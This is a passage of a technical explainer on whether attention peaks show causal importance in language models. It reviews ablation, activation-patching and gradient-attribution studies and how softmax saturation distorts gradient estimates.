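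In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used the first intervention in the table above, setting a weight to zero and renormalising the rest. They renormalised because an output vector much shorter than any in training might produce misleading results. Their models sorted texts into five or ten classes, such as star ratings or topics.

For each text, "Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) compared the effect on the output of erasing the largest weight in the final attention layer with the effect of erasing a random one. Erasing the largest weight had the greater effect in the vast majority of cases, and most exceptions were near-ties. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4. It grew only when the gap between the weights was larger still, as it is in near-one-hot rows.

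In recurrent models whose final attention layer weighed whole sentences, neither erasure changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. In about 8% to 12%, only erasing the largest weight changed it. Serrano and Smith suggest that the class rarely changes because the evidence is often spread across a text. For example, several sentences of a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

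*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* says this study found that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused catastrophic failures. That overstates the single-weight results, in which a randomly chosen weight seldom mattered more than the largest one, and when it did, the difference was usually very small.

The evidence against attention as a measure of importance is stronger for groups of words. Serrano and Smith erased attention weights from largest to smallest until the predicted class changed, then repeated the test in order of the gradient for each weight. In every model with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words before the attention layer), the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

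Models that attended directly to words needed far fewer erasures when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words than when it was recurrent. With no encoder, they needed even fewer, and attention weights were about as good a guide as gradients, or better. This supports the view that mixing between words is a large part of the problem.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the shuffled and adversarial weights on two grounds. First, Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them, whereas a model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others. Second, another set of weights that gives the same output doesn't make the original explanation false, because a prediction can have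 more than one adequate explanation.

They proposed four tests, which they applied to recurrent classifiers.

1. **Uniform weights.** They trained models that had to give every word the same weight. If such a model does as well as the original, the task doesn't need attention and can't reveal much about it. On two news datasets, the difference was less than one point of F1, a score that combines false alarms and misses, so they dropped both datasets.
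2. **Random seeds.** They trained the same model eight times from different starting values to see how much attention weights vary anyway. On short film-review sentences, the weights were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes, they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's very different alternatives were less remarkable.
3. **Guide weights.** They gave the trained attention weights to a simple model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this model too.
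4. **A trained adversary.** They trained a second model to match the first model's predictions on all texts while making its attention weights as different as possible.

The table gives the F1 scores from the first, third and fourth tests on the remaining datasets.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews (SST) | Long reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, trained attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
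| Recurrent, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, guided by the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple, guided by the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, the simple model did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself. Trained attention therefore contains information about which words are useful, even to a model that has no access to their context.

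The adversaries could have quite different attention weights from the original models and still make the same predictions. On long reviews, one adversary had an average divergence of 0.405 from the original weights and an F1 score of 0.906. But large divergences usually reduced accuracy more than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested. The simple model also performed poorly with the adversaries' weights except on anaemia, where a few predictive words probably limited how much the adversary could change the weights.

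The results for long reviews also support Jain and Wallace in one respect. The adversary scored 0.905, although the simple model scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights. The adversary had presumably learned to carry information to the words it attended to, although those words were not very informative on their own. A trained model can therefore classify well while attending to words that a reader would rightly call unimportant.

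### What survives of the dispute

Jain and Wallace warned that a peak on a word doesn't establish that the prediction depended on that word, and this holds for the models they tested. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed it by training their own adversaries, and they advise against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction. But they also showed that trained weights are not arbitrary. An alternative attention row can show that a peak was unnecessary, but not that the model didn't use it in the original run.

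The correlation argument is weaker than it first appeared. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes later work by Neely and colleagues, who found little agreement among a range of importance measures. If the measures disagree with each other, their disagreement with attention doesn't show that attention is wrong. Chaszczewicz also cites Vashishth and colleagues, who argue that attention explains more in other language tasks than in the single type these studies covered.

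There is some evidence that sharp attention rows are more informative than flat ones. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) ranked the vectors entering the attention layer by weight and estimated how much information the vectors at each rank contained about the model's output. When the weights were nearly equal, a vector's rank was a poor guide to how informative it was. Increasing the differences between the weights made rank a better guide in most cases. Rank was most reliable in a recurrent network with additive attention, which computes scores with a small neural network, and less reliable with the scaled dot product that transformers use.

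Unlike all these classifiers, a transformer has many attention rows for each prediction. Another head can attend to the same word, and the residual stream carries each position's own vector past the attention. A peak in one row is therefore probably even less likely to be necessary for the prediction.

### Retrieval heads

Heads that copy tokens show the clearest link between attention peaks and predictions in large language models. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a short sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question that the sentence answers. They counted a head as copying a token from the hidden sentence if its attention peaked on that token when the model generated the same token. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies.

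They calculated this score over about 600 tests per model. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, their threshold for a retrieval head, and about half or more scored zero.

They then disabled heads in order of retrieval score. Disabling about 50 heads, roughly 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the hidden-sentence test below 50. Disabling the same number of random heads did much less damage. In a more realistic test, where the model answered questions about recent news articles, disabling retrieval heads reduced F1 by up to 23.1%. Disabling these heads had little effect when the model answered from its own knowledge without writing out its reasoning.

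When the researchers disabled only the strongest heads, the model often retrieved part of the sentence, such as the sandwich but not the park where one should eat it. As they disabled more heads, the model invented answers more often. Models with no heads disabled also sometimes invented answers, and in those cases the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, a typical attention sink.

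So a peak is good evidence of causal importance when the head belongs to this group and the model is writing the token that the head attends to. Otherwise the evidence is much weaker. The test also favours attention, because the hidden sentence is the only source of the answer and the model must repeat it word for word. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score may miss heads that retrieve information for paraphrasing or reasoning. The score also doesn't measure the height of the peak, and neither does the grammar test of BERT's heads.

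### Learning which heads' weights predict influence

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed a method that learns from interventions how far to rely on each head. They call it AT2. It estimates the influence of a source, such as a word or sentence in the prompt, on a passage that the model has written:

$$\tau(\text{source}) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(\text{source})$$

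Here $a_h$ is the total attention weight that head *h* gives the source, averaged over the tokens of the passage, and $\theta_h$ is a learned coefficient for that head. A head with a peak of 0.9963 contributes 0 if its coefficient is 0, while a head that gives the source a weight of only 0.30 contributes 0.60 if its coefficient is 2.

To learn the coefficients, the researchers blocked all attention to a random half of the sources, recorded how much the probability of the passage changed, and repeated this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted these changes. The process takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but estimating influence in a new text then takes less than half as long as a single run, while measuring it directly with comparable accuracy takes at least 32 runs.

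AT2 predicted the effects of removing sources about as well as methods that perform many removals for each text. Averaging the attention weights of all heads worked less well, and did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. When this model answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game, one head attended to all three field-goal distances in the report, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. The average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

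Attention weights evidently contain enough information to estimate a token's causal importance, if one knows which heads to rely on. But a large coefficient for a head means only that its weights predict influence. The head may attend to the words that matter without passing on anything the model uses, so one has to remove it to find out whether it has a causal role.

### Raising and lowering attention in recent models

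Some recent experiments change how much attention tokens receive instead of removing the tokens. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added up to 2 points to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in all heads of four small models. At a distance of five tokens, this raised the average weight on these tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter Llama, seemed to get worse in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, and improved in some cases but got worse in others in OPT-1.3B.

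Yet the tokens themselves sometimes mattered. At 16 of 21 distances, replacing prepositions in OPT-1.3B's input hurt predictions more than replacing the same number of content words. The researchers conclude that these tokens contribute through what their vectors contain, not through the attention they receive. This conclusion is too strong, because information from those vectors can reach other positions only through attention. The results show that additional attention didn't help. Even this finding is tentative, because the Llama tests used only two random seeds each and the researchers did not check the change in attention at longer distances.

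Raising attention is an especially poor way to test a near-one-hot row because the top weight has little room to increase. In the worked row, adding 2 to A's score raises its weight only from 99.63% to 99.95%. Subtracting 2 from the original score still leaves the weight at 97.3%.

Another limitation of lowering attention to a token is that other tokens may already carry information from it. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reduced attention to a claim in the prompt while the model wrote its answer, which did not consistently help eight further models answer correctly. The prompt tokens could still attend to each other normally, so their vectors continued to carry information about the claim. For example, if the colon in "Capital of Kenya:" has taken in information from "Kenya" in an earlier layer, cutting a later head's attention to "Kenya"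 does not remove that information from the colon's vector.

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of text inserted into a model's context. The kind that received the most attention did not affect the model's behaviour, and the only kind that did ranked third in attention. The comparison covers only 36 matched cases. It also averages attention across the heads of a single layer, so it is more a warning about averaged attention maps than a test of individual peaks.

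### How often removing a head matters

Removing or replacing a single head usually has little effect. *Representations in Motion* (2026) replaced individual heads' outputs with those from another run, and only a handful of heads in the middle layers had a large effect on the answer. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) found that disabling most heads in layers 15 to 27 barely increased the model's error. So, as in the translation models, a peak in an arbitrary head is weak evidence of causal importance.

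Groups of heads chosen by intervention can matter much more. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used simple prompts that vary the number and order of two symbols to find heads that affect how a model weighs evidence. They then disabled eight of these heads on a different task, in which the model must identify which of two claims has more reports supporting it. Average accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they disabled random heads from the same layers.

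*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) disabled six heads that its measures had identified as dominant, and F1 fell by only 0.007 to 0.014. The measures may have picked the wrong heads, or other heads may be able to do the same work.

### When another head reads the same word

Suppose a second head also attends from the colon to "Kenya", and a later layer needs to receive the country from only one of them. With invented numbers, the probability of "Nairobi" might depend on the two heads like this:

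| | Second head reads "Kenya" | Second head's weight on "Kenya" set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| First head reads "Kenya" | 95% | 95% |
| First head's weight on "Kenya" set to zero | 95% | 5% |

Setting either head's weight on "Kenya" to zero alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tested only one head at a time would conclude that attention to "Kenya" doesn't matter. Setting both weights to zero at once lowers the probability by 90 percentage points. Removing the word from the text would have the same effect if no other part of the model could supply the country.

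The first row is still near-one-hot, A accounts for nearly all of that head's output, and "Kenya" is the most important word for the meaning. The test shows that this route is unnecessary while the other one is available.

Removing random combinations of heads helps to reveal such redundancy. Suppose a researcher cuts each of the two heads in a random half of the runs. Cutting the first makes no difference when the second is intact, but lowers the score by 90 points when the second is also cut, so the average effect of each head is 45 points instead of zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' random removals have the same advantage when two sentences in a prompt contain the same fact. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten heads already have 1,024.

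### When other heads compensate

In the example above, the second head does the same thing in every run, but sometimes a second head changes its behaviour when the first is removed. Suppose the first head adds 2.99 points to the score for "Nairobi", and a head in a later layer normally adds nothing but adds 2.8 points when the first is removed. Removing the first head then lowers the score by only 0.19, although that head contributed 2.99 in the original run.

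In GPT-2 small, other heads made up for most of the lost performance after researchers disabled the three main Name Mover Heads. Wu and colleagues also describe retrieval heads as compensating for each other, but the model's partial answers could equally come from weaker heads that were already doing the same work.

The researcher can tell the two cases apart by recording the later head's output with and without the first head. If the output stays the same, the heads are redundant. If it changes, the researcher can remove the first head again while holding the later head at its original output. The score then falls by the full 2.99 points, which is the first head's effect in the original run, without the compensation. The drop measured when the later head is allowed to change is what the model loses without the first head.

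### Inputs unlike any seen in training

An intervention can also make a word or head look more important than it is. Setting a head's output to zero may give later layers a vector they never received in training, and that alone may make the prediction worse. Renormalising avoids the zero, but in the worked row it multiplies the weights of B, C and D by about 270, as deleting a sink would. The head then outputs a mixture it might never produce on its own. Deleting "Kenya" from the text leaves "Capital of:", which is strange input for every layer.

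A safer method is to replace the head's output with its output from a similar text. A researcher could run the model on "Capital of Peru:", save the head's output at the colon, and insert it at the same point in the run on "Capital of Kenya:". If the prediction changes to "Lima", general disruption is a poor explanation, because it would be unlikely to produce that particular answer. If the prediction stays "Nairobi", the head may still matter, because other parts of the model may carry the same information or compensate for the change.

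### Choosing the right slice, measure and controls

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a more basic problem in existing code for removing heads from GPT-2 small. The model joins the outputs of a layer's heads into one vector and multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them. The code set part of the result to zero after this multiplication, which removed part of every head's output instead of all of one head's output. The correct method sets the head's part of the vector to zero before the multiplication.

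Huang compared the two methods on a task in which the model reads four random words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods correlated at only 0.057, and the methods shared none of their five most important heads.

Accuracy can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of these word sequences right and none of the sums in a separate arithmetic test. Accuracy can't fall below zero, and near 100% it may not change when the model becomes less certain. Huang therefore measured the log probability of the correct answer. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered it by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts the probability by about a third.

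To check that the five heads were special, Huang selected them on half of the sequences and tested them on the other half. They clearly stood out from random heads, whose average effect was 0.029 nats, and from other heads in the same layers, whose average was 0.051. But removing the five also lowered the probability of correct answers to the sums. The damage was somewhat greater on the copying task than on the sums (p = 0.078), and this difference was weaker in a larger repeat (p = 0.274).

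Three of the five heads are in the first layer, so they can't be basic induction heads, which need information from an earlier layer. They may do something GPT-2 needs for almost any text. A fair test of the head that attends to "Kenya" would therefore include removing other heads from the same layer, and checking whether removing this head harms texts that don't mention a country just as much.

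## Using gradients when the softmax is saturated

Every intervention requires at least one more run of the model, and a large model has far too many parts to test one by one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects of interventions from gradients.

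A gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes when a quantity inside the model changes very slightly. One backward pass, which works through the network from output to input, computes this rate for every attention score, weight and vector. Multiplying the rate by the size of a planned change estimates the effect without running the model again. The estimate is good if the rate stays about the same over the whole change, but the rate varies when the softmax is saturated.

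### How a weight responds to a score

A position's score appears in its own exponential and in the total that divides it. Differentiating the softmax therefore gives

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j(1-\alpha_j), \qquad \frac{\partial \alpha_k}{\partial s_j} = -\alpha_j\alpha_k \quad (k \neq j)$$

The derivative of an attention weight with respect to its own score is largest when the weight is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. For A in the worked row, the derivative is 0.9963 × 0.0037, or about 0.0037.

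Suppose A's score fell from 8 to 0. Using the gradient, we would estimate that A's weight falls by 8 × 0.0037, or about 0.03, to 96.7%. Recomputing the softmax gives 8.3%, so the true fall is about 31 times the estimate. Most of that fall happens between scores of 5 and 0, where A's weight drops from 93% to 8.3%. The gradient at 8 gives only the slope at that score, where the curve is nearly flat.

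### The score's gradient and the weight's gradient

In the "Capital of Kenya:" example, A ("Kenya") would add 3 points to the output score for "Nairobi" at full weight, and C would add 1. If later layers pass these points on unchanged, the score's gradient with respect to A's weight is 3. This gradient, $g_j$, depends on the value vector and the later layers, and saturation in the row does not shrink it.

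The gradient with respect to A's score also has to pass through the softmax. With *z* for the output score, it is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k \alpha_k g_k\Big)$$

The bracket is the difference between the number at a position and the weighted average of its row. In a near-one-hot row, the peak has almost all the weight, so the average is close to the peak's own number and the peak's bracket is close to zero. For "Kenya" it is 3 − 2.99 = 0.01.

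The table compares this case with one in which A is an empty sink, B would add 3 points at full weight and C would add 1.

| | Gradient for A's weight | Gradient for A's score | True change if A's score falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is "Kenya" | 3 | 0.010 | -2.52 points |
| A is an empty sink | 0 | -0.008 | +2.05 points |

The gradient for the score is about as small for "Kenya", which supplies the answer, as for the empty sink, so a tiny value doesn't show that the head is idle. Only the gradient for the weight distinguishes the two. Clark and colleagues measured gradients for weights when they studied BERT's separators, so saturation alone can't explain the small values they found. Serrano and Smith's gradient rankings also used gradients for weights.

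The gradient for the sink's weight is calculated with the other weights held fixed, so its value of 0 doesn't mean that the model can do without the sink. The effect of moving a little weight from A to B depends on the difference between their gradients, which is 3 here.

Score gradients can also vanish in unsaturated rows. Suppose two positions have half the weight each and identical value vectors. Lowering either score alone moves weight to the other position and leaves the output unchanged, although lowering both would change it. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. They found an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset, using thresholds they chose only to make the cases countable. Self-repair needs at least two sizeable weights,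 so it doesn't explain the small gradient in the worked row.

The GIM method changes the backward pass in three ways, one of which is to divide the scores by 2 and recompute the softmax before taking its gradient. In the worked row, this would put A's weight at 91% and raise $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ from 0.0037 to about 0.08. More of the gradient gets through, but how much more depends on the chosen divisor and not on any particular intervention.

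### Attribution patching and its false negatives

Replacing a vector inside the model with the corresponding vector from another text, as in the swap between Kenya and Peru, is known as activation patching. Attribution patching estimates the result from a gradient:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (n_{\text{reference}} - n_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial n}$$

Here *n* is the vector to replace, such as a key, a query or a head's output. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every such vector in the model.

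Suppose the reference text has no country at A's position, and the replacement key would score 0. Patching that key lowers the output score by 2.52 points, but the estimated drop is only 0.08. A researcher who ranks thousands of vectors by their estimates would probably never test this one. False positives do less harm, because directly testing the top candidates exposes them.

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching's estimates with real activation patching in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. When the largest model had to name the country a city is in, attribution patching gave low ranks to many keys and queries with large true effects. In many of these cases, replacing the key or query changed the attention weights considerably, as one would expect if saturation had hidden the effect.

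Their remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. If one key changes and its score moves by $\Delta$, the new weight is

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha\,e^{\Delta}}{1-\alpha+\alpha\,e^{\Delta}}$$

and the other weights keep their proportions to each other. For A, with $\Delta$ = -8, this gives the correct 8.3%. Multiplying each weight's change by its gradient and adding up the results gives a drop of 2.52 points. The estimate is exact here only because the example assumes that later layers pass the points on unchanged.

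This correction takes less than two additional forward passes for all keys and queries together. On the city prompt, it accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives.

A second correction deals with cancellation. A vector's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers may have opposite signs, and a small error in estimating either can then make their sum look negligible. Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which takes about one backward pass per layer. They recommend both corrections for a single pair of prompts, but only the recomputed softmax for attention averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to differ from prompt to prompt. They tested one family of models on a few sets of prompts, and compared the rankings of the estimated effects, not their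 sizes.

The effect of patching also depends on the reference text. If "Peru" replaces "Kenya", the new key probably matches the colon's query just as well. Patching the key would then truly have little effect, though patching the value could change the answer to "Lima".

### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a path from a reference point to the actual input, instead of taking it only at the end. For A's score, with the other three fixed, the calculation is

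$$\int_0^8 \alpha_A(1-\alpha_A)\,ds_A = 0.914$$

which is exactly the true change in A's weight. In practice one evaluates the gradient at a few points. At scores of 1, 3, 5 and 7 it is 0.158, 0.229, 0.065 and 0.010. Multiplying the average by 8 gives 0.924, so four evaluations are nearly enough here.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses this method to explain a single attention weight. The path starts with every score at 0, where all the weights are equal, and raises the scores in proportion until they reach their actual values. If component *i* adds $C_{ij}$ to the score of position *j*, its share of A's weight is

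$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \alpha_A(t)\Big(C_{iA} - \sum_j C_{ij}\,\alpha_j(t)\Big)dt$$

A component that raises every score equally gets a share of zero, as it should. In the worked row, the shares add up to 0.746, which is A's actual weight minus its weight of 0.25 at the start of the path. The paper approximates the integral with 64 steps.

The number of steps matters because much of the path may also lie where the softmax is flat. If A's score were 48, four evenly spaced points would give an estimated change of 0.31 instead of the true 0.92, since only one falls near the steep part. *EAP-GP* (2025) reports a similar problem when researchers use integrated gradients to find important connections between components. It replaces the straight path with one that depends on the model and avoids saturated regions.

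### Relevance propagation through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Voita and colleagues used to rank translation heads, needs a rule for attention. One rule treats the attention weights as constants, so relevance reaches a source position only through its value vector. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule and replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from relevance propagation.

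Under this rule, saturation can't reduce the credit "Kenya" receives for its value. But the rule gives no credit to the head's queries and keys, so it can't be used to explain why the head attended to "Kenya" rather than another word.

AttnLRP, another version, does pass relevance through the softmax. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that AttnLRP's softmax rule amounts to multiplying each score by its gradient, so it has the same problem with saturation. The rule also depends on the absolute scores, even though the weights depend only on the differences between them. In the worked row, A's score of 8 gets a relevance of 8 × 0.010, or 0.08, but subtracting 8 from every score would make that relevance 0 without changing the weights. AttnLRP can still give "Kenya" credit through the token's value vector.

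Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared their estimates with activation patching on 100 sentences like the one about Mary and John, in eight models. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with relevance patching. The gains were largest for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. The comparison didn't examine queries and keys separately, so it isn't evidence that the method solves the problem of saturated attention.

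### Comparisons on language models

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds a second-order term to attribution patching to account for how the gradient changes. In the worked row, this raises the predicted fall in A's weight from 0.03 to 0.15, still far below the true fall of 0.91. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives a predicted fall of 0.95.

They tested several methods on real models by comparing each attention head's estimated effect with the effect of patching it. The table gives the average error for the five most important heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task uses sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the fact task tests factual knowledge.

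| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too expensive | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too expensive | 71.4 |

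With five steps, the error fell to about 3% on the name task in two of the models but stayed near 50% on the fact task, which is closer to "Capital of Kenya:". In Pythia-410M, a single second-order step made the estimates much worse because the replacement vectors were too far from the originals.

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network after the patched component, and argue that corrections at the component itself, including Kramár and colleagues' remedy, can't remove it. Their evidence comes from neurons, where the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own and almost uncorrelated with it. Keys and queries feed directly into the softmax, so a local correction can still matter a great deal for them. Zhang and Wang left the recomputed softmax out of their comparison because it works on different components.

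GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of Zhang and Wang's 13 tasks, but Edin and colleagues report that it did better on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its average score was 2.13, compared with 0.93 for attribution patching and 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked parts of a model and replaces the rest with their values from another text. The results may differ because GIM estimates what happens when several attention scores change together, and the benchmark tests groups of components, while Zhang and Wang measured one head at a time.

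The benchmark's score also needs careful interpretation. It would be about 1 if the selected parts reproduced the full model's preference for the right answer at every size. A higher score means that they favour the answer more strongly than the full model does, perhaps because the selection leaves out heads that oppose it. On the benchmark's other measure, distance from the full model's behaviour, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients.

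Edin and colleagues also ranked input words with each method and measured how much the prediction changed when they removed the highest-ranked ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores over six datasets were 0.41 for the gradient times the input, 0.47 for integrated gradients, 0.65 for AttnLRP and 0.67 for GIM, where higher is better.

GIM's softmax change doesn't seem to account for much of its success. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, removing it lowered the average from 0.68 to 0.65, while removing either of GIM's other two changes lowered it to 0.46 or 0.52. In the smallest Qwen model tested, the results were better without the softmax change on five of the six datasets.

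A newer method, *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), combines gradients with repeated interventions. It gives each component a score, partly replaces the low-scoring components with their values from another text, and uses the gradient of the resulting error to adjust the scores. It repeats these steps, keeping a different number of components each time. The method leads the benchmark's official ranking with 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score may be this high partly because some selections strengthen the answer, but Arora and colleagues also report good results on a separate measure of whether small selections still favour the right answer.

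### Costs, and when to intervene directly

| Method | Cost | Effect of a saturated row |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | One forward pass per component | None, since it runs the real softmax |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all components | Can badly underestimate keys and queries |
| Attribution patching with recomputed softmax | Less than two further forward passes | Corrects the weights but not errors in later layers |
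| Relevance patching | Same as attribution patching | Gives queries and keys no credit |
| Second-order correction | Two backward passes per head and step | One step may be far too few |
| Integrated gradients for each head | One backward pass per head and step | Depends on sampling the steep part of the path |

Zhang and Wang estimate that running ten steps of integrated gradients for every head in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 25 days on one GPU for a single task.

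Activation patching is better than a gradient for testing a claim about one attention peak. Patching takes one additional forward pass per text, so a gradient saves almost no compute and adds avoidable error. Gradients are more useful for searching thousands of heads and positions for candidates, which a researcher can then patch directly. Kramár and colleagues also recommend ordinary patching for whole layers, because the effects of such large changes are less likely to be proportional to their size.

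A search may still miss important components. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random subsets of the components that ranked low, which gives a statistical upper limit on the size of any effect the search missed.

Zhang and Wang instead divide the second-order term by the original estimate and treat a ratio above 0.3 as a warning. Lowering A's score from 8 to 0 gives a ratio of about 4, so the warning works even though the one-step correction fails. In Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong, so a flag is a reason to test a component directly rather than discard it.

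### Why a saturated head can be slow to learn

Training also relies on gradients, so saturation can keep a head's attention on the wrong token. Suppose the row in the worked example peaks on A, but only B's value would improve the prediction, by one point if B had all the weight. The gradient for B's score is 0.0025 × 0.9975, or about 0.0025. If all four weights were equal, it would be 0.19, about 76 times as large.

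Each additional point of margin divides this gradient signal by about 2.7. With only two positions and fixed values, gradient flow would take roughly 390 times as long to close a margin of 12 as one of 6.

A's value vector, by contrast, receives 99.6% of the gradient that reaches the head's weighted sum. Training may therefore change the head's output when it attends to A long before it shifts attention to B. Values also change in proportion to their attention weights in the model that Varre and colleagues analyse.

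A real head may still escape saturation, because it uses the same query and key matrices for every row of every text. Gradients from unsaturated rows can change those matrices, which may shift the saturated row too. Adam, a widely used training method, also rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size, so a small but steady gradient can still produce a normal-sized step. This helps less when other rows give the same parameters much larger gradients, because the rescaling then depends mostly on those gradients.
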